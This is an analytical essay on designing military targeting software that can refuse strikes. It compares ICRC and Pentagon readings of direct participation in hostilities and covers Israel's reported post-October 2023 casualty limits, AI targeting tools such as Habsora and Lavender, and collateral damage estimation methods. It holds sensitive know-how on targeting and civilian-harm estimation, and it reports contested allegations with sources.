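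Article 54 of the Protocol also protects water supplies. It restricts attacks on objects that civilians need to survive, even if those objects have become military objectives. The ICRC considers this rule generally customary. The United States accepts the ban on starving civilians as custom, but not every part of the article. Neither Iran nor the United States is a party to the Protocol, so how a system guarded a desalination plant from either side's attacks would depend on whose view of custom its designers had followed.

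The International Criminal Court has already issued arrest warrants for senior Russian figures over attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply, Lattimer reports. The charges include both directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive civilian harm. The warrants do not establish guilt, and the attacks have continued. In October 2026 a Russian strike left more than 350,000 people in Dnipro without power, while Ukraine hit a refinery that supplied jet fuel to Russia's air force, according to International Business Times' *More than 350,000 people lost power in Dnipro* (2026).

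### Pressure as a military advantage

Trump tied his threats to the reopening of the strait or the signing of a deal. *Bridge Day and the Law of War* (2026) points out that this is a coercive aim and doesn't explain how any particular bridge helps Iran's forces. The July official instead cited cutting the supply route to a naval base, which is a recognisable military advantage, whether or not each bridge was on that route.

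Schmitt doesn't count political, economic or psychological gains as military advantages, or general pressure on an enemy to stop fighting, so an attacker can't count the hope that a blackout will turn people against their government. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission came close to the opposite view when it ruled on Ethiopia's bombing of a power station. It saw "few military advantages more evident than effective pressure to end an armed conflict".

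The commission had a point, since armies fight largely to make the other side stop. But if such pressure alone counted as a military advantage, an attacker could claim one from bombing almost anything whose loss civilians would feel. The requirement that the object contribute to military action would still exclude many targets, but not a power station with one military customer. Much of the protection for dual-use objects therefore depends on the advantage being military.

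Trump's July threat to strike a bridge or power plant for every attack on a ship resembled a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy obey the law. The Protocol, which binds Russia and Ukraine, bans reprisals against civilian objects. The United States disputes that customary law contains the same ban. Even so, Schmitt argues that the threatened strikes would not qualify as reprisals, partly because only the victim of a violation may carry out a reprisal. Iran could not justify hitting Kuwaiti water plants as a reprisal against the United States either.

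A system that can refuse strikes could require a military reason for each target and reject "reopen the strait" as an answer, but it could not easily detect a false reason. A planner might enter "supply route" while the president wanted the bridge destroyed for leverage, and both purposes might be real. Lattimer notes that, under the International Criminal Court's case law, the presence of a legitimate target does not rule out the crime of attacking civilians. A system therefore cannot establish that a strike is lawful just by checking that the planner entered a valid reason.

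### One substation, two ways of counting

Suppose a substation supplies power to an enemy radar site and 200,000 people. The radar has no generator, and disabling it would open a safe route for aircraft, so everyone agrees that the substation is a military objective. Staff expect an attack to kill 4 civilians directly and the outage to kill another 60, mostly through failed medical equipment and unsafe water. These numbers are invented.

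The commander judges that silencing the radar would justify no more than 20 civilian deaths. The law sets no such number, but a fixed figure makes the effect of the counting rule easier to see. One system counts only direct deaths, while the other also counts later deaths that the staff can reasonably foresee. The staff could instead attack the radar itself, which stands near houses. They expect this to kill 6 civilians but leave the power on.

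| Attack | Direct deaths | Later deaths | System counting direct deaths only | System counting foreseeable later deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | 4 | 60 | Counts 4: allow | Counts 64: refuse |
| Radar | 6 | 0 | Counts 6: allow | Counts 6: allow |

The value of the radar is the same in both systems, and so is the value of each civilian life. They reach opposite results on the substation because one leaves out 60 people. Changing the commander's limit would not help much, since the systems would give opposite results at any limit from 4 to 63 deaths. Removing the limit would not help much either, because the commander would still receive an estimate of either 4 or 64 deaths, and an estimate of 4 gives little reason to hesitate.

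The counting rule also affects the choice between targets. Attackers must consider alternatives that achieve the same result with less civilian harm. The direct-deaths system would rank the substation as safer, with 4 deaths compared with 6 for the radar. The other system would rank the radar as safer, because it would count 64 deaths for the substation and still 6 for the radar. An officer who trusted the first system's ranking could in good faith pick the attack that killed ten times as many people.

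If later deaths count, someone still has to decide how far ahead to count them. Suppose 12 of the 60 would die within three days and the other 48 within two months. A system with a three-day window would count 16 deaths and allow the attack on the substation, but with a two-month window it would count 64 and reject it. Someone might choose three days simply because forecasts of repairs and disease become unreliable after that.

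The Pentagon's general counsel might control the legal reading on paper while a technical team controlled the casualty model. If the team shortened the model's window in a routine update, the substation would become an approved target even though the manual had not changed. Requiring legal approval for changes to the model would prevent this only if the lawyers knew that the window was a legal choice.

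## The Red Cross guidance on when civilians may be attacked

Any estimate of civilian deaths, such as the 4 or 64 in the substation example, depends on which civilians the law protects. A force may aim at civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it may leave them out of the proportionality estimate when it attacks something nearby. The treaties don't define direct participation.

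In May 2009 the ICRC published its own reading, *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), which contains ten recommendations with a commentary on each. Melzer was then a legal adviser at the ICRC, which adopted the text as its institutional position.

### Five meetings without a consensus

The ICRC began the project in 2003 with the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law. Over the next five years they held five meetings in The Hague and Geneva, each with 40 to 50 lawyers from armed forces, governments, universities and humanitarian organisations. The lawyers spoke for themselves, not their employers, and their remarks are unattributed in the published records.

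Schmitt, the former US Air Force lawyer, took part throughout and wrote one of the papers the discussion centred on. He recalls that the project began with private contractors, whom the United States was then hiring in large numbers for Iraq and Afghanistan. The experts soon turned to irregular forces such as Hamas, Hezbollah and al-Qaeda. This made agreement harder, because the experts were now discussing when armies could kill their main opponents.

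The experts still disagreed near the end of the process. According to a background paper by the ICRC (2008), which collected the points still in dispute for the last meeting, 26 experts had sent written comments on a draft. The organisers had planned a consensus document, but when they circulated the final draft, a "significant number" of experts, including Schmitt, asked the ICRC to delete their names in case readers took them as endorsements. The ICRC then published the guidance without naming any participant and stated that the views were its alone. Outsiders therefore can't count how many experts backed each recommendation, although Melzer's footnotes often record which opinion prevailed at the meetings.

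The argument continued in a New York University law journal. Schmitt (2010) examined the guidance's tests for direct participation, and Ken Watkin, a retired Canadian brigadier-general, focused on armed groups. William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, wrote about timing, and W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer, wrote about restraint in the use of force. Melzer replied to all four.

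### Harm, causation and purpose

Under the guidance, an act is direct participation only if it meets three requirements together.

The act must be likely to reach a threshold of harm. Any harm to a side's military operations or capacity is enough, including non-violent harm such as clearing its mines or tapping its commanders' telephones. To reach the threshold, an act that does no military harm must be likely to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected property. A civilian who refuses to tell soldiers where the enemy is hiding doesn't reach it, because withholding help doesn't count as harm. Schmitt thought the test should also cover acts that strengthen a force, since a commander worries about the enemy's gains as much as his own side's losses.

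The harm must also follow directly, which Melzer defines as "in one causal step". A civilian who fires a mortar meets this requirement, but the banker who financed it and the scientist who designed it do not, because they only helped build the capacity to do harm. Few modern operations involve a single step, so an act also counts under the guidance if it is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. Everyone running a drone strike therefore takes a direct part, from the person who marks the target to the radio operator, although only one of them releases the missile.

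Schmitt objected that nobody at the meetings had proposed requiring a single causal step. He gave the example of a civilian who reports troop movements to an intelligence centre, where analysts study the report and pass it to planners, who may wait before attacking. The integral-part clause probably covers this informant if the report leads to a particular attack, but not if the analysts file it for general use. Schmitt conceded that the single-step wording might just be a clumsy explanation. A programmer would still have to choose a test, because counting causal steps would protect the informant from attack, while checking for a link to a particular attack might not.

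The last requirement, belligerent nexus, is that the act must be designed to support one side by harming another. Melzer bases this on the objective purpose of the act, not on the person's feelings, so even a child or a civilian acting under threat can lose protection. Bank robbers who shoot at police do not meet the requirement, nor does a villager who shoots at soldiers to stop them looting and killing. A crowd that blocks a road to help insurgents escape takes a direct part in hostilities, but refugees fleeing along the road do not, even if they delay an army just as much. A drone's camera might show much the same scene in both cases.

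Participation includes preparing for a specific attack, travelling to it and returning, as well as the attack itself. Someone who loads bombs onto an aircraft for tomorrow's raid is already participating, but someone who drives the same bombs to a depot for unspecified later use is not.

### Cooks, farmers and fighters

An enemy may attack a soldier in a state's army at almost any time, whatever the soldier's job. Armed groups seldom have formal enlistment or uniforms for everyone, so the guidance counts as members only those with a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. These members stop being civilians, and an enemy may attack them even when they are doing nothing hostile. The group's recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also fight.

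Schmitt pointed out that an enemy may therefore bomb an army's cook at any time, but may attack an insurgent group's cook only while he is taking part in the fighting. Watkin also thought the guidance treated the two sides unequally. Schmitt would treat every member of an organised armed group as a target. He saw no reason for a force that has captured a reliable membership list to ask what each member does, and where membership is unclear, the law already presumes that a person is a civilian.

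Melzer defends the narrower test by arguing that affiliation with an irregular group may rest on family, clan or coercion, so a broad definition of membership would allow attacks on many people who never fight. He compares a group's support staff to the contractors who accompany a state's army, who also remain civilians. The comparison answers part of the complaint, since many armies hire civilian cooks, who also keep their protection. But it doesn't explain why a cook in uniform should have less protection than an insurgent cook who does the same work.

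Civilians without a combat function regain protection from attack each time their participation ends. A farmer who plants a bomb at night loses protection while he prepares, travels and returns, and recovers it once he has hidden his equipment and gone back to farming. Lawyers call this the revolving door. Melzer defends it as a deliberate part of the law, because past attacks don't reliably predict future ones and soldiers usually can't tell whether a man at home intends to fight again. While he is protected, they may still arrest him, or use force under the rules for policing and self-defence.

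Boothby argued that the guidance defined the period of participation too narrowly. Schmitt would let a force attack participants until they clearly withdrew, either by a public act or by staying out of the fighting for an extended period. If the force reasonably failed to notice that they had withdrawn, they would bear the risk of being attacked. Schmitt argued that insurgents often leave before their bombs explode, so their hideout may be the best place to stop them.

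The hideout example is weaker than it looks because people who live together and mount repeated attacks will often have a continuous combat function, and the guidance already allows a force to attack them there. The main disagreement is over people who fight several times without joining a group, perhaps for money or under pressure. A system using Schmitt's rule would need a threshold for how long non-participation must last to count as "extended". The law specifies neither a three-month nor a twelve-month limit, but a system using the first might protect a farmer whom the second would leave on the target list.

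### What Israel's Supreme Court decided

Israel's Supreme Court addressed some of these questions in December 2006, before the ICRC finished its guidance, when it ruled on the government's policy of targeted killings. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel had brought the case. The government argued that the words "for such time" bound only states that had joined treaties such as Additional Protocol I, which Israel had not. Schmitt recounts that the court rejected this argument and then considered what the words meant.

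The court treated members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians. However, according to the passages Melzer quotes, it held that a civilian who makes such an organisation his "home" and commits a chain of attacks loses protection for the whole chain, including the short rests between attacks. It reasoned that each rest was preparation for the next attack. The court also ruled that forces may not attack a civilian participant if they can use a less harmful means, such as arrest and trial. It accepted that arrest might be impossible or too dangerous for soldiers, but thought arrest could be especially practical in territory the army occupied.

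So the government could keep attacking committed members between operations, but it had to consider arrest. The court's reading prevailed in Israel because the court could bind the government and the ICRC cannot. An Israeli officer couldn't override the ruling by rewriting a military manual. A system that applied the judgment might accept a sleeping member of an armed group as a target but delay the strike until someone had recorded why soldiers could not arrest him.

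Under its combat-function test, the ICRC's guidance would often give the same answer about a committed member. It sets stricter limits on targeting someone who attacks repeatedly without belonging to a group, because Melzer rejects the view that a person continuously loses protection based only on repeated acts and a presumed intention to continue.

### When a lawful target could be arrested

Melzer also cited the Israeli judgment to support the most disputed part of the guidance, its limit on violence against people who have lost protection. He wrote that a force may use no more violence against them than it needs for a legitimate military purpose. His example is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who telephones targeting information to an attacking air force. The caller is directly participating in hostilities, but if the side under attack firmly controls the area, its troops may be able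 to arrest the caller without extra risk to themselves or to bystanders.

Schmitt replied that the detailed rules of targeting already take military necessity into account, and that no state practice supports it as a separate requirement. Parks denied that the ICRC had the mandate or the expertise to write this part. Melzer's text is milder than some of the criticism suggests. It leaves the assessment to the commander and doesn't require troops to accept additional risks to take an armed enemy alive. Melzer also records that no expert at the meetings claimed a force could lawfully kill someone where there was manifestly no military need. If his record is right (he was a party to the argument), the experts agreed about this extreme case but disagreed about how far the law restricts a force in less obvious ones.

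A programmer would have to resolve this disagreement. If restraint is a legal duty, not knowing whether troops can arrest the person is a reason to refuse the strike, but if it is only policy, a commander with enough authority may waive the question. Planning software for aircraft may have no information about nearby ground troops, and would then have to either stop and request it or assume that arrest is impossible.

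### A presumption is not a percentage

Surveillance often leaves a person's role uncertain, so a military AI system needs a rule for doubtful cases. Melzer applies the Protocol's presumption of civilian status to a person's conduct and group membership too, so a force unsure whether a man is carrying ammunition or farm tools must assume he is carrying tools. The certainty Melzer requires depends on the intelligence available, the urgency of the decision, and the harm that a mistake would do to the force or to civilians, but it doesn't have to reach the standard of a criminal trial.

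The Pentagon took a different view in 2015. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on the law-of-war blog Articles of War, notes that the first edition of the Pentagon's manual stated that customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status. Another post on the blog explains that the Pentagon feared that fighters without uniforms would exploit such a presumption, and that the presumption would put civilians in more danger.

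The July 2023 revision reversed this, so commanders must now presume protection unless the available information "indicates" otherwise. The Department of Defense said the update gave greater clarity about protecting civilians, but Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, argued that it created confusion about implementation. The Pentagon changed a fundamental legal position by editing its own manual, which required no new treaty or court judgment.

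The revision moved the American rule closer to the ICRC's, but neither rule states how much information is enough. Take a town of 1,000 adults, 10 of them fighters, and software that flags 9 of the fighters. The software also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 others, or about 50 people. A developer could truthfully advertise that it finds 90% of fighters and clears 95% of civilians. Yet only 9 of the 59 people flagged, about 15%, would be fighters. (The numbers are invented, but any search for a few people in a large population has this problem.)

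If the system treated every flag as information that "indicates" a target, the presumption would protect hardly anyone the software had misclassified. The designers could instead require, say, 95% confidence that a person is a fighter. But a fixed figure would fit Melzer's standard badly, because a guard with two seconds to judge an approaching car can't gather as much evidence as planners who have watched a house for a month. Schmitt describes the relevant doubt as enough to make a reasonable combatant hesitate, but programmers would still have to choose the confidence level below which the software pauses.

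### Five people under two readings

The Pentagon's manual defines direct participation more broadly than the ICRC does. It includes acts that are integral to combat operations or that contribute effectively and substantially to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain them. General support, such as buying war bonds, doesn't count, although the US government has claimed that helping a war-sustaining activity can be direct participation. The manual lists considerations for commanders to weigh instead of the three requirements that the ICRC says an act must meet. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the two approaches.

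In the table, "target" means only that a force may aim at the person. The attack must still satisfy the other rules.

| Person | ICRC guidance | Pentagon's manual |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb maker assembling roadside bombs in a workshop | Protected, unless the work is part of a specific attack | Target if the assembly is close in time or place to the bombs' use |
| Driver taking ammunition to a firing position at the front | Target | Target |
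| Volunteer standing on an arms depot to deter an air strike | Protected, and counted in the estimate of civilian harm | Depends on the case; the commander may find direct participation |
| Worker in a munitions factory far from the fighting | Protected, although the factory is a military objective | Protected, although the factory is a military objective |
| Part-time fighter at home between attacks | Protected, unless he has a continuous combat function in an armed group | Target if he has a pattern of taking part and has not permanently stopped |

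The ICRC's experts disagreed about whether a civilian who makes bombs may be attacked. Melzer classes assembling and storing a bomb as building capacity, much like factory work. Schmitt thought the bomb maker was more like a lookout, because the group will probably use the bomb soon and nearby, even if nobody has picked the target yet. Software could measure the distance from the workshop to the fighting more easily than it could discover whether the maker had a particular attack in mind. The American test is therefore easier to automate in this case, but that doesn't show it is the better reading of the law.

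Melzer distinguishes volunteers who physically obstruct troops, for example by giving fighters cover in a street, from those who stand on a building that an aircraft could still destroy. Volunteers on a building can deter an attack only because the law protects them, so he concludes that they keep that protection. Schmitt replied that an attacker loses the same advantage either way. He wanted to leave the volunteers' deaths out of the proportionality estimate, though he did not want forces to shoot them. With 12 volunteers on the depot and nobody else nearby, a system that followed Melzer would count 12 expected civilian deaths, and one that followed Schmitt would count none.

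The Pentagon accepts in its manual that parts of the guidance match customary law, but states that the United States has not accepted significant parts as accurate statements of that law. Schmitt quotes a British manual from 2004 and a US Navy handbook from 2007, which leave direct participation to be decided on the facts of each case. Those two texts and the Israeli judgment are weaker evidence of how states received the guidance, because they predate its publication in 2009. Schmitt predicted that states would be sceptical, but a state that never commented may have agreed, disagreed or paid no attention.

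### The case for the ICRC as the machine's authority

The statutes of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement give the ICRC a mandate to work for the understanding and faithful application of humanitarian law. The ICRC isn't trying to win any war, so it has little reason to expand the list of lawful targets during one. It has also published its tests with worked examples, which outsiders could use to check a machine's decisions. If allies built the same reading into their systems, those systems would classify the bomb maker the same way, whether as a target or a civilian.

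However, states make international law, not the ICRC. Melzer concedes in the guidance that it is neither treaty nor custom, and that only states or a competent court can give a binding interpretation. A system that followed it could refuse an order that the commander's government considered lawful, on the authority of an organisation the government had never agreed to obey. Schmitt adds that states won't accept rules that endanger their survival, and that the guidance repeatedly gives too much weight to humanity relative to military necessity. The ICRC's neutrality doesn't fully answer his objection, because its staff would not have to face a bomber whom a narrow rule had protected from attack.

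The guidance would also be awkward to encode. Melzer warns that its sections make sense only together and that its examples can't replace an assessment of the circumstances. If an engineer copied the rule on the revolving door but omitted continuous combat function, the system would protect every off-duty insurgent, which the ICRC never proposed. And if the ICRC revised the guidance, someone would have to decide whether to update every system built on it.

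A government could avoid the problem of consent by adopting the guidance itself and stating any exceptions. The government would then hold the change authority, and the ICRC would be the source of the text. More modestly, the government could use the guidance as a check on its own reading. The system would let an attack go forward to the remaining tests if the person was a target under both readings, refuse if the person was protected under both, and send every disagreement to a lawyer. Of the five people in the table, an attack on the driver would go forward to those tests, the factory worker would be safe from direct attack, and the other three cases could all be referred to a lawyer. A commander in a fast-moving battle might not tolerate so many referrals.

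## Israel's casualty limits after October 2023

On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, while gunmen were still inside Israel, the Israeli high command issued an order letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes on Gaza that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The New York Times reported the order in December 2024, and Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* summarizes the newspaper's investigation in detail.

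The order allowed the military to bomb low-ranking fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when they were alone outside, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. Like Schmitt, the Israeli military regards every member of Hamas's armed wing as a lawful target, and it told the Guardian that this legal position did not change during the war. The order changed how many bystanders an officer could endanger to kill one member.

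### Limits stricter than the law

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says a commander's discretion is subject to international law and to "additional restrictions" in the military's own regulations and orders. Similarly, the Pentagon told Savage, in *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, that its standards for reducing civilian casualties were often much stricter than the law of war required.

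Rules of engagement can forbid attacks that a government's lawyers consider proportionate, or allow only senior officers to approve them.

Israel had tightened its practice in this way before. In 2002 its air force killed Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's armed wing, with a one-ton bomb that also killed his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. The deaths caused an uproar in Israel and abroad, according to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. In 2003 the air force attacked a meeting of Hamas's leaders with a quarter-ton bomb because it feared a larger one would kill the other people in the building. The leaders escaped. A one-ton bomb might have been lawful, given who was in the room, but after the Shehade strike the commanders had strong reasons not to use one.

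An officer whose attack breaks the rules of engagement disobeys an order, even if the attack is lawful. But a headquarters can relax those rules within hours, without a new treaty or a court's permission.

### The reported limits

The Times based its account on dozens of military documents and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped select or approve targets.

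| Period | Reported limit on civilians at risk |
|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | Usually none; five in some cases; rarely ten or more |
| 7 October | Up to 20 per strike, on a mid-ranking officer's approval |
| 8 October | A total of 500 a day across all strikes, in addition to the limit per strike |
| About 10 October | No daily total |
| From November | Half the earlier number per strike for low-level targets |

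The daily cap was purely a matter of policy, because proportionality applies to each attack and the law sets no limit per day. If every strike put 20 civilians at risk, 25 strikes would reach the cap of 500. Israeli military sources told the Times that the cap was a precaution meant to limit the number of strikes. Schmitt thought mid-level officers might have taken it for a quota. Once the high command removed the cap, officers could approve as many strikes as they considered lawful.

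The military accepted far more civilian deaths in strikes on senior Hamas commanders. Ynet puts the number at over 100 for some strikes and Reuters at "as many as 100", while one of +972's sources spoke of hundreds. The precautions changed too. In 2014 the military telephoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of the armed group Islamic Jihad, and used a small warning strike before it bombed his house. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, and the strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family.

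+972 and Local Call reported a similar limit eight months before the Times did. According to Dawn, two of their sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. A copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database adds that the army had previously allowed none for such targets. Two anonymous sources would be weak evidence on their own, but the Times, which also drew on documents, reported nearly the same figure. The conflict monitor Airwars counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to its *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. That count is consistent with a higher limit but doesn't confirm it, because it doesn't show how many deaths the staff expected or how many of the dead were fighters.

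The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed. It said its forces had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the law", and pointed to the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels under Gaza and the use of civilians as shields. A senior officer told the paper that Israel had believed its existence was under threat and needed to carry out thousands of strikes quickly.

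In its reply to the Guardian about +972's reporting, the IDF said that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. This is compatible with a limit of 20 if officers made the assessment as well as checking the limit. But one of +972's sources said that a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" allowed staff to strike every target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. If officers worked like that, they used the number instead of making the assessment.

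### Software that suggests more targets

The high limit mattered more because the military had a large supply of targets. It used up its prewar target list within days, according to Ynet, and then relied heavily on Habsora ("the Gospel"), a system that combines data such as telephone calls and satellite images. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-assisted targeting centre produced 100 a day during fighting in 2021.

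+972's sources said that Habsora recommended attacks on the homes of suspected fighters, and that a person looked at each recommendation but did not need to look for long. A second tool, Lavender, holds information about people. An article for the Lieber Institute cites +972's reports that Lavender generated at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks and had an error rate of 10%.

The military rejects much of this account. It describes Habsora as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to investigate, and Lavender as a database that nobody may use as the sole basis for identifying a target. However, its wording on Habsora has shifted. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the system "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", but the military later denied that its tools can generate targets on their own. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in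 Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge +972's claims unless the military gives them access to the systems.

A limit on civilian deaths per strike does not cap the total. If each strike is expected to kill four civilians, 10 strikes a day will kill about 40 and 100 strikes about 400, even though each strike is within a limit of five. The limit also does not catch mistaken identity. If software wrongly marks a shopkeeper as a fighter and staff expect three of his relatives to die with him, they will count three civilian deaths and one dead fighter, when the attack would kill four civilians for no military gain.

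### How staff estimate civilian deaths

A limit on expected deaths needs an estimate to compare with it. Militaries call the work of producing one collateral damage estimation. The main American document is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), whose later editions set the method that American planners use. In outline, the work goes like this:

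1. Staff identify the target and check that the current rules of engagement allow an attack on it.
2. They choose a weapon and look up how far from the point of impact it could harm people or damage buildings. This distance is the collateral effects radius.
3. They search the area within the radius for homes, schools and other civilian objects, and check the list of sites that forces may not strike.
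4. If they find any, they try a smaller bomb, a different fuse or angle, or another time of day.
5. If civilians would still be at risk, they estimate how many people will be there at that hour and what share of them the weapon would kill or injure.
6. The commander receives the estimate, judges whether the harm would be excessive, and passes the decision upwards if it exceeds their authority.

An August 2026 Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus for the American training course lists a casualty worksheet, tables of effects radii and estimation software among its materials. The 2015 edition of the Joint Chiefs' instruction lets American officers release the estimation method to foreign governments for allied operations, so two allies could calculate expected deaths in the same way and still apply different limits.

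The fifth step contains most of the guesswork. The Times found that the Israeli military often estimated the number of civilians present using a crude statistical model, based mainly on mobile phone use across a wide area. In earlier operations, staff had usually watched the specific building.

Such a model can underestimate deaths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a block of flats has 40 residents and phone use in its district has dropped by 75%. The model assumes that three-quarters of the residents have left, which leaves 10. If the bomb would kill everyone inside, the estimate is 10 deaths and the strike falls within a limit of 20. But if all the residents stayed, the strike would kill 40 people, and the officer would have unknowingly approved it at twice the limit. Such a model can also overestimate deaths. Defense Daily quotes an argument that recalibrating the American model would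 prevent false alarms about civilian deaths as well as underestimates.

Even a perfect count of the people in the building would not settle whether to include later deaths, as in the substation example.

### A limit on authority

Militaries mostly use casualty thresholds to decide who may approve a strike. Under the Israeli order, mid-ranking officers could approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. Senior officers could go higher, and they approved strikes that endangered about 100. The order let mid-ranking officers make decisions that senior officers had usually kept for themselves.

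A threshold therefore doesn't determine whether an attack is lawful. An attack that would kill 19 civilians along with a single lookout could easily be excessive, even though it falls below the limit. An attack that would kill 25 might be proportionate if it stopped a rocket battery firing on a city, and it would only need a more senior officer's approval.

The United States used a threshold in the same way when it invaded Iraq in 2003. According to press accounts, air commanders needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike expected to kill about 30 or more civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all.

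For strikes outside areas of active hostilities, such as those in Yemen, President Obama's 2013 policy required "near certainty" that no civilian would be killed or injured. This standard limits the chance of any civilian harm, whereas a threshold limits the expected number of deaths, so a strike can meet one and fail the other. Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of killing a wedding party of 40 and will otherwise kill no civilians. The expected number of deaths is two, so the strike passes a threshold of five. It would probably fail the near-certainty standard, although the policy never defined "near certainty" as a percentage.

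American forces again used numerical casualty limits in Iraq and Syria, where the 2013 rule did not apply. Defense Daily reports that these "non-combatant casualty cut-off values" became common during the campaign against Islamic State, and that the Pentagon quietly removed them from its doctrine in 2018. The first Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes away from battlefields, and President Biden tightened them in 2022. In early 2025 the press reported that the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had relaxed them again and given commanders more freedom to choose targets. That September he promised officers an end to "overbearing" rules of engagement. Neither step included a public casualty limit, so outsiders can't compare current American limits with Israeli ones.

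American policy on acceptable civilian deaths changed at least four times in little more than a decade, while Articles 51 and 57 of the Protocol did not change. A system built to enforce the policy by refusing strikes would have needed a new setting each time.

### Ten strikes under two limits

The table below lists hypothetical strikes and assumes a system that blocks any strike whose expected civilian deaths exceed its limit. The last column gives the proportionality judgement of one commander, who assumes that killing a single junior fighter at home justifies no more than three civilian deaths. Another commander might choose one or ten.

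| Target | Expected civilian deaths | Limit of 5 | Limit of 20 | Commander's legal judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher in a field | 0 | Allow | Allow | Proportionate |
| Weapons store | 2 | Allow | Allow | Proportionate |
| Junior fighter at home | 4 | Allow | Allow | Excessive |
| Observation post | 5 | Allow | Allow | Proportionate |
| Junior fighter at home | 7 | Block | Allow | Excessive |
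| Anti-tank team firing from a house | 9 | Block | Allow | Proportionate |
| Junior fighter at home | 12 | Block | Allow | Excessive |
| Rocket workshop | 18 | Block | Allow | Proportionate |
| Junior fighter at home | 20 | Block | Allow | Excessive |
| Brigade commander | 35 | Block | Block | Proportionate |

With a limit of 5, the system allows four strikes, with 11 expected deaths in total. With a limit of 20, it allows nine strikes, with 77 expected deaths. Expected deaths rise sevenfold while the number of strikes slightly more than doubles, because the higher limit allows the most harmful strikes. Halving the limit from 20 to 10, as the Israeli military reportedly did in November 2023, would allow six strikes, with 27 expected deaths.

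Neither limit matches the commander's legal judgement. The lower limit allows an excessive attack on a junior fighter and blocks three attacks that the commander considers proportionate. The higher limit allows all four excessive attacks. No single limit would match the last column, because the commander accepts 35 deaths in an attack on a brigade commander but rejects 4 in an attack on a junior fighter.

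Suppose the system also refuses any strike that the commander has judged excessive. With the limit at 5, it then allows three strikes, with 7 expected deaths. Raising the limit to 20 adds only the anti-tank team and the rocket workshop, for a total of 34 expected deaths. Without the legal check, the same increase adds five strikes, including three that the commander has judged excessive.

### How far experts agree on "excessive"

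The table gives one commander's judgement, but a system designer would want to know whether other competent people share it. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested this in *Unreliable Protection* (2020), an experiment with 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate.

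The researchers examined whether the answers converged, whether they responded to relevant factors, and how well they resisted bias. According to the abstract of *Unreliable Protection*, the academics and officers did well at responding to relevant factors, but the public did not. The experts failed to agree on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. *Study Reveals*, from the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank where two of the researchers presented the work, adds that the level of agreement differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, and that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

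A survey with two scenarios can't show how much experts would disagree about a wider range of targets. The participants also risked nothing by their answers and had no staff or intelligence to consult. The Israeli officers' answers in particular, which concerned a hypothetical war, were a poor guide to later orders. Within a few years of the study, after the October 2023 massacre, the Israeli command let officers endanger 20 civilians to kill a junior fighter.

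Still, the experiment weakens the case for using a fixed number in place of the law. If trained people disagree about the right number, an engineer who sets the limit at 20 sides with some experts against others. The experts at least adjusted their answers to relevant factors, which a single limit for every target cannot do.

Three of the researchers followed up the study in 2022 with *In Bello Proportionality*, which argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes an approach based on virtue ethics, which looks to the character of the person deciding. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would instead focus on the steps a military takes before it decides to attack and on how it investigates the harm afterwards.

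Cohen's approach is much easier to build into software. A system can refuse to continue until someone has recorded the estimate, the alternatives they considered and the reason for the attack, though it can't assess whether the reason is good. A bolder design would use the spread of expert opinion. If nearly all of a panel considered the expected deaths excessive for a given target, the system would refuse, and if only some did, it would send the case to a lawyer. The government would then have to choose the panel, and the difference between Americans and everyone else suggests that the choice would affect which cases the system refused.

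### Refusing for policy or for law

A system that refused only unlawful strikes would let an officer ignore the rules of engagement. Few governments would want that, since they issue the rules partly to stop lawful attacks that would damage them politically. Enforcing only the casualty limit would allow the attack on the junior fighter, even though four expected deaths would be excessive. A system that can refuse strikes therefore needs both checks, and its designers have to decide whether to keep them separate.

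If the checks are separate, each can have its own rule for who can override it. When the system blocks the attack on the brigade commander, it can report that the reason is policy and name the headquarters that may approve an exception. When it blocks an attack as excessive, the officer who wants to carry it out should not be able to lift the block alone. Someone with legal authority would have to review the facts again and record a reason.

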